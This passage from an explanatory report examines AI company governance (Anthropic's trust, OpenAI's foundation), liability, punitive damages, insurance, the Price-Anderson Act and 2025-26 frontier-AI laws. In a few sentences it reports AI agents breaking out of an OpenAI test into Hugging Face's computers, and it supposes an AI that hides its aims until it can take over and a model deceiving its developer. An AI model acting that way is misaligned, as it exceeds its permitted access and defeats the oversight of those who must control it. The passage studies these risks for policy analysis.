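Anthropic put about 5% of its shares, worth $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund that is separate from the trust and has no votes.

### What either body has stopped

No public record seems to show either body delaying or blocking a model. OpenAI presented its 2026 pauses as the company's own decisions, and Amodei announced Anthropic's delays. The trustees or the safety committee may have pressed for these pauses and delays in private, but managers facing lawsuits and lost customers had their own reasons to hold models back.

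There is a little more evidence of what the trust and the foundation didn't stop. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, two months before the trust's directors became a majority of the board. The company's policy had said the board would consult the trust before such changes, but no objection from the trustees seems to have become public. At OpenAI, the power to halt a release was little use when agents broke into Hugging Face, because the break-in happened during a test.

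The attorneys general imposed the clearest restraint by keeping OpenAI's nonprofit in control when its own board was ready to give up that control. Unlike the trustees and the foundation's directors, they answer to voters, depend on nobody in the company and can go to court.

### Share listings, staff and the need for capital

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave outside investors very little formal power. Before the listing, holders of preferred shares elected one director, and afterwards the founders' special share outvoted everyone else on the seats that the trust didn't control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that directors will serve staggered three-year terms once that share lapses, which would slow a hostile takeover. Anthropic also warned investors that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI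 Trust Fire The CEO?*, and this warning makes it harder for them to complain later.

Spending commitments may constrain the trust more than shareholders do. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice the amount due within a year, so the trust's directors could probably insist on a delay of some months without endangering the company. But the total commitment is nearly seven times the cash, and Anthropic has to earn or raise the rest. A halt of several years could bankrupt it, and its models and staff would then probably go to somebody else.

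Employees now also have more to lose from a delay. Those who weren't founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, but most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days, until as late as May 2027, to sell the rest. Trustees who forced a long delay that spring might face a revolt like the one that brought Altman back. Staff who have already sold could be less worried about a delay, or could afford to resign in protest at a dangerous release.

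OpenAI may list its shares as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A listing would let the foundation sell some of its stake and depend less on OpenAI's share price, but it would also give OpenAI's staff and investors a daily measure of how much money caution costs them.

### Would trustees hold back in a race?

A trustee can't restrain a rival company, but having no shares should still change the trustee's calculation in Tan's model of the AI race. Without the prize of 100, deploying first gives a payoff of −0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −210, while letting the rival deploy first gives −200. The trustee would therefore prefer to hold back if the rival's system is equally safe.

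But if the trustee thinks the rival has only a 70% chance of avoiding disaster, coming second means an expected loss of 300, and going first is better by 90. So trustees who believe their own company is the safest will race too, even without a financial motive. Anthropic consults on who becomes a trustee, and people who doubt that the company is safer than its rivals may not be asked or may not want the job.

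It also matters whether the trustees can judge the danger. thezvi calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees in 2023 included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, but none of the four in October 2026 had made a career in that field. Anthropic must notify the trust before taking some steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed both to the board.

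Defenders of such bodies can fairly reply that a power over appointments can work before anyone uses it. Suppose a chief executive values a risky release at 10 and keeping the job at 40. The threat of dismissal deters the release if there is more than a one-in-four chance that the directors would permanently remove the chief executive. Outsiders would then see nothing happen, so the trust's quiet record is not a good reason to dismiss it. But the threat must be believable, and after November 2023 a chief executive with loyal staff has less reason to believe it.

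### Companies that foundations already own

Charitable foundations have controlled large European companies such as Carlsberg, Novo Nordisk and Bosch for decades. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Steen Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned Danish companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others. These results fit the hope that foundations look further ahead, although founders may tend to leave a company to a foundation when it is already stable.

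Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, found that foundation-owned companies did better financially when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's. If the same is true of safety, which they didn't study, the overlap between the boards of OpenAI's foundation and company is a weakness.

Bosch's structure comes closest to Anthropic's design. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of its capital but has no votes, and a separate trust with almost no capital has 93% of the votes. Bosch still supplied engine software that Volkswagen and other carmakers used to cheat emissions tests, and the trustees, who had no share in the profit, either didn't know or didn't stop it. In 2019 German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million for failures of supervision.

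A foundation can also use its power to make a company move faster. In October 2025 the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk disagreed with the company's board over how quickly to replace directors, after Novo lost ground to an American rival in weight-loss drugs. The chairman and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chairman took over as chair of the board.

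## Liability and insurance: charging AI developers for risk before the harm

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation give some control over AI to people who gain less from a risky release than shareholders do. A government can also make developers pay for more of the damage they might cause. The law already does this for small accidents. If a company's faulty heater burns down a house, the owner can sue, which gives the company a reason to make safer heaters. The threat of a lawsuit has much less effect for the largest risks.

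### When the loss is bigger than the company

Suppose a company worth 10 has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The expected harm is 10, but the company can't pay more than the 10 it has, so it counts an expected cost of only 0.1. *The Judgment Proof Problem*, a 1986 paper by the economist Steven Shavell, analyses this situation. Lawyers call someone "judgment proof" if they can't pay what a court orders. Limited liability makes the problem worse by protecting a company's owners, but a person without that protection can run out of money too.

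The company may enter a business that society would be better off without, since to the company any profit above 0.1 seems to justify an expected harm of 10. It may also take too little care. A safety measure that costs 1 and halves the risk would save society 5 on average, but the company only 0.05.

Shavell found that how much care a company takes depends partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. If proper care means a measure that costs 0.07 and halves the risk, a company under strict liability will skip it, because the measure saves the company only 0.05. A company under the negligence rule will pay for it, because the measure removes all of its liability and so saves 0.1. The company would not pay for the measure that costs 1 under either rule.

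The largest AI developers can pay for a lot of damage. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares, which would cover 150,000 deaths at the $10 million that US agencies put on a life, though its shares would presumably fall sharply after such a disaster. A start-up with an equally dangerous model could pay for far less. In Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI that kills a million people. At the same value per life, the company would owe $10 trillion. Weil argues that once a loss is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether the loss might be even larger.

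After extinction there would be no court and nobody to sue. An AI developer's owners would lose everything with or without liability law, so the law gives them no additional reason for caution.

Lawsuits are also slow. The Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had a partial meltdown in 1979, and the last litigation over it ended in 2003. Few executives who make a risky decision will still be in their posts 24 years later.

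### Making small accidents pay for large risks

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging AI developers for the largest risks while there is still a court to award damages and a solvent company to pay them. When an AI system causes a small accident, the court would add punitive damages, beyond the victim's loss, for the much larger disaster the same conduct could have caused. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is to make the damages developers expect to pay roughly match the harm they expect to cause.

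Suppose a company worth 200 runs a system with a 10% chance each year of a small accident that does 1 of harm. The system also has a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe that would do 10,000 of harm, so the expected harm from catastrophe is 10 a year. To charge the company that amount through small accidents, which happen once in ten years on average, a court has to add 100 to each award. In general, if a catastrophe of size L has a yearly chance q and the small accident has a yearly chance s, the extra award is

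qL/s.

A safety measure that costs 3 a year and halves both risks would save the company only about 0.15 a year under ordinary liability. With the extra awards it would save more than 5, so the company would pay for it.

The method works only if small accidents happen fairly often before a catastrophe. If the yearly chance of a small accident were 1% instead of 10%, the award would have to be 1,000, five times what the company is worth, and the company would be judgment-proof again. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability handles a risk badly if the risk is unlikely to produce "warning shots". An AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over would produce no warning shots.

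A company could also prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe any less likely. A filter that costs 1 a year and stops only the small accidents would save the company about 10 a year but save society 0.1. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes this problem. He would make the award depend heavily on how much preventing the small accident would also reduce the large risk. An agent that breaks out of a test and into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, might justify a large award, but a chatbot that gives bad tax advice would not.

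But the court still has to estimate the large risk. The extra award is $10 million if the court thinks one accident in a million like this one would kill a million people, and $1 billion if it thinks the figure is one in ten thousand. Experts hired by each side could disagree by that much in good faith.

American law is another obstacle. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* points out that victims generally have to prove negligence and that courts can award punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional, and the award in the example is a hundred times the loss. Weil wants strict liability for frontier AI, which he compares in *Your AI Breaks It?* to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Victims would then not have to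 prove negligence, but they would still have to prove that the AI caused the harm. That could be hard if a criminal used the model, another company had modified it, and the developer held most of the records.

A larger award would change the incentives in Tan's model of the AI race. In that model, deploying first is worth 70 more than coming second, and a shared disaster doesn't affect the choice because it harms a developer equally either way. A charge of more than 70 that fell only on whoever deployed first would make holding back the better choice. If only one country imposed the charge, though, its developers would hold back and a foreign rival could still cause the disaster. Weil also accepts that courts couldn't sensibly make a developer pay for harm done by rivals it had provoked into hurrying.

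Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. With liability, a government doesn't need to know which safety measures work, because a developer facing the right charge would look for them itself. This advantage is largest when regulators know much less than developers, but a court trying to set the right charge would also know less than developers.

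### Paying a premium every year

A government can also require a company to insure itself before it does anything dangerous. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of someone with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000 on average. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. If the insurer can see how careful its customers are, cutting the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point then saves $500 in premiums, compared with $100 without insurance.

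For someone with a short time horizon, the date of a payment matters as much as the amount. A chief executive who plans to leave next year can ignore a lawsuit that might come in 2040, but an insurance premium reduces this year's profit. Compulsory insurance could also help Weil's scheme when small accidents are rare. Insuring against a 1% yearly chance of a 1,000 award would cost 10 a year, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. This would require the law to let insurers cover punitive damages, which some American states forbid.

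Shavell notes that compulsory insurance can shut out people whose activity is worth its risk but who can't afford the premium in advance. A young AI company whose profits are years away might be in that position. Requiring a minimum level of assets instead could shut out even more such companies, and would favour the largest ones.

A more serious difficulty is that insurance can make a company less careful. If the insurer can't tell whether a company is taking care, the company pays the same premium either way, and the insurer pays for any accident. Shavell describes an electric utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. Once insured, the utility might skip extra inspections or staff training that it would have paid for if its own $200 million were at risk. An AI insurer could check whether a developer keeps its models secure, but it would find it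 much harder to judge whether training had given a model safe goals, since developers can't reliably judge that themselves.

Insurers price car insurance from records of millions of crashes, but for an AI catastrophe they would have to rely on opinion. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts gave, on average, a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If every such catastrophe cost exactly $100 billion, fair premiums for the whole industry would come to $4.3 billion a year. If the experts' estimate is ten times too high, they would come to $430 million. Saeri and colleagues say their numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, so an insurer would have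 little basis for choosing between the two figures.

Insurers also rely on their customers not all having accidents at once, but a flaw in one widely used model could harm millions of people on the same day. No insurer has $10 trillion, so one that promised to cover a loss that large would itself be judgment-proof, and could profit from selling the cover too cheaply. "Underwriter hazard", the temptation to leave later losses to successors, would then affect the whole company.

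Weil's more recent framework combines strict liability, punitive damages, and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to a notice from Harvard College (2026) for a talk he gave in February.

### Nuclear power since 1957

The United States has tried something similar with nuclear power. In the 1950s, electric utilities and reactor makers didn't want to build plants that might bankrupt them, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which guaranteed money for victims but limited how much the industry would have to pay. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

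| Layer of cover for one accident | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The site's private insurers | $500 million |
| Second | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% on the second layer | The same owners | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

After a severe release of radiation, reactor owners have to give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't need to prove negligence. Private insurers charged about $1.1 million in 2025 for $500 million of cover at a site with one reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The premium is 0.22% of the cover, so insurers seem to put the yearly chance of having to pay the full amount at no more than about one in 450.

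Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, at no more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor, and a careless owner pays the same share as a careful one. The layer therefore adds nothing to owners' current costs and doesn't directly reward caution, but it gives every owner a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. The industry set up its own inspection body after Three Mile Island, though owners also had another reason to do so, since they feared that another accident would turn the public and regulators against nuclear power.

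Critics call the cap a subsidy, because owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. A similar three-reactor accident in the United States would have a cap of $47.8 billion, leaving at least $42 billion for Congress or the victims to cover. Supporters reply that victims get money faster and more reliably than through ordinary lawsuits. The nuclear industry says nobody would build new American reactors without the cap, and the Congressional Research Service says the limits were crucial to starting the industry.

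Both sides can be right, since a subsidy can make an industry possible. The size of the subsidy depends on the chance of a very bad accident. If one reactor could cause $90 billion of damage, the cap leaves about $74 billion uncovered. If the chance of such an accident is one in 100,000 each year, the cap is worth about $740,000 a year to the owner, less than the insurance premium. At one in 10,000, it is worth $7.4 million. Even a large subsidy may have done some good if the reactors replaced coal plants, whose owners didn't pay for all the harm from their smoke either.

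No American nuclear accident has yet led to claims above the first layer of insurance. Insurers paid about $71 million for Three Mile Island, including money for families who evacuated. We can't credit insurance with much of this good record, because federal inspectors also watch the plants and owners have their own reason to prevent a meltdown, which would cost them the reactor.

A similar pool for AI would have few members. Five developers would each have to pledge $3 billion to match the second layer, and the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of a million deaths. But frontier developers know more than any insurer about one another's methods, and a pledge of that size would give them a reason to object when a rival is careless.

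### What the law requires of developers

California and New York passed laws regulating frontier AI developers in September and December 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. All three put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models and puts further duties on those that provide the most capable models.

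| Law | Main duties | Time to report a serious incident | Yearly outside audit | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety plan | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish and follow a safety plan | 72 hours | Yes, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
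| EU, AI Act | Assess and reduce the risks of the most capable models | Without undue delay | No, but the European Commission can order an evaluation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

None of these laws charges developers for risk, so a developer that follows its published plan pays no more for releasing a very dangerous model than for releasing a safe one. Illinois can charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of administering the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The EU's rules go furthest because they require developers to reduce risks as well as describe them.

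The Illinois audit is new among the states. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no similar requirement in California or New York, though WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first grows large enough. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* before final passage barred auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and barred developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result. These terms are better than those bond-rating agencies had before 2008, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds and could take their business elsewhere.

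However, the auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the law and followed its own plan, not whether the model is safe, so a developer with a weak plan could pass. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the law would make private auditors reach "highly subjective" conclusions. An audit of the model's safety would need even more judgement.

The reporting rules may also not cover the accidents that Weil's proposal depends on. In the same version of the Illinois bill, losing control of a model counted as a serious incident only if somebody died or was hurt. A model deceiving its developer could count without any injury, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not have qualified. The bill did require large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from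 models they use internally. These summaries could reveal some dangers before an accident.

The state fines are small for companies this large. For a developer that only just reaches $500 million in revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue, or about two days' worth. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a source quoted by Reuters, and at that rate it earns $3 million in about 24 minutes. The EU's maximum fine would be nearly $2 billion, or 11 days' revenue, which is large enough to matter to a board. Repeated violations could cost more, and a published audit that found serious failings might hurt a developer more than any of the state fines.

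McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois bill does not let private citizens sue under it, so enforcement depends on the state's attorney general. Ordinary lawsuits remain possible, but some legislators have proposed limiting them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill introduced in February 2026, would shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Price-Anderson also limited liability, but it made reactor owners buy insurance and give up most of their defences in return.

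California legislators considered two related bills in 2025. SB 813, as first drafted, proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI models and giving developers of certified models help in defending against injury claims. This would reward developers for accepting outside checks, but it would also weaken the threat of a lawsuit in cases where the certifier had missed a problem. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct, which would help buyers and regulators judge whether to trust an audit.

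None of the fines in the table falls on executives personally, and the White House accord has no penalties. Shavell suggests criminal punishment for cases where money is too weak a deterrent, because someone who can't pay for a disaster can still go to prison. Under Price-Anderson, staff and directors of contractors that run the US government's nuclear sites can face criminal penalties if they "knowingly and willfully" break safety rules. Britain's rules for senior bankers also hold individuals responsible. If an AI executive broke the Illinois law, the company would pay the fine, and the executive could resign and keep all of their shares.
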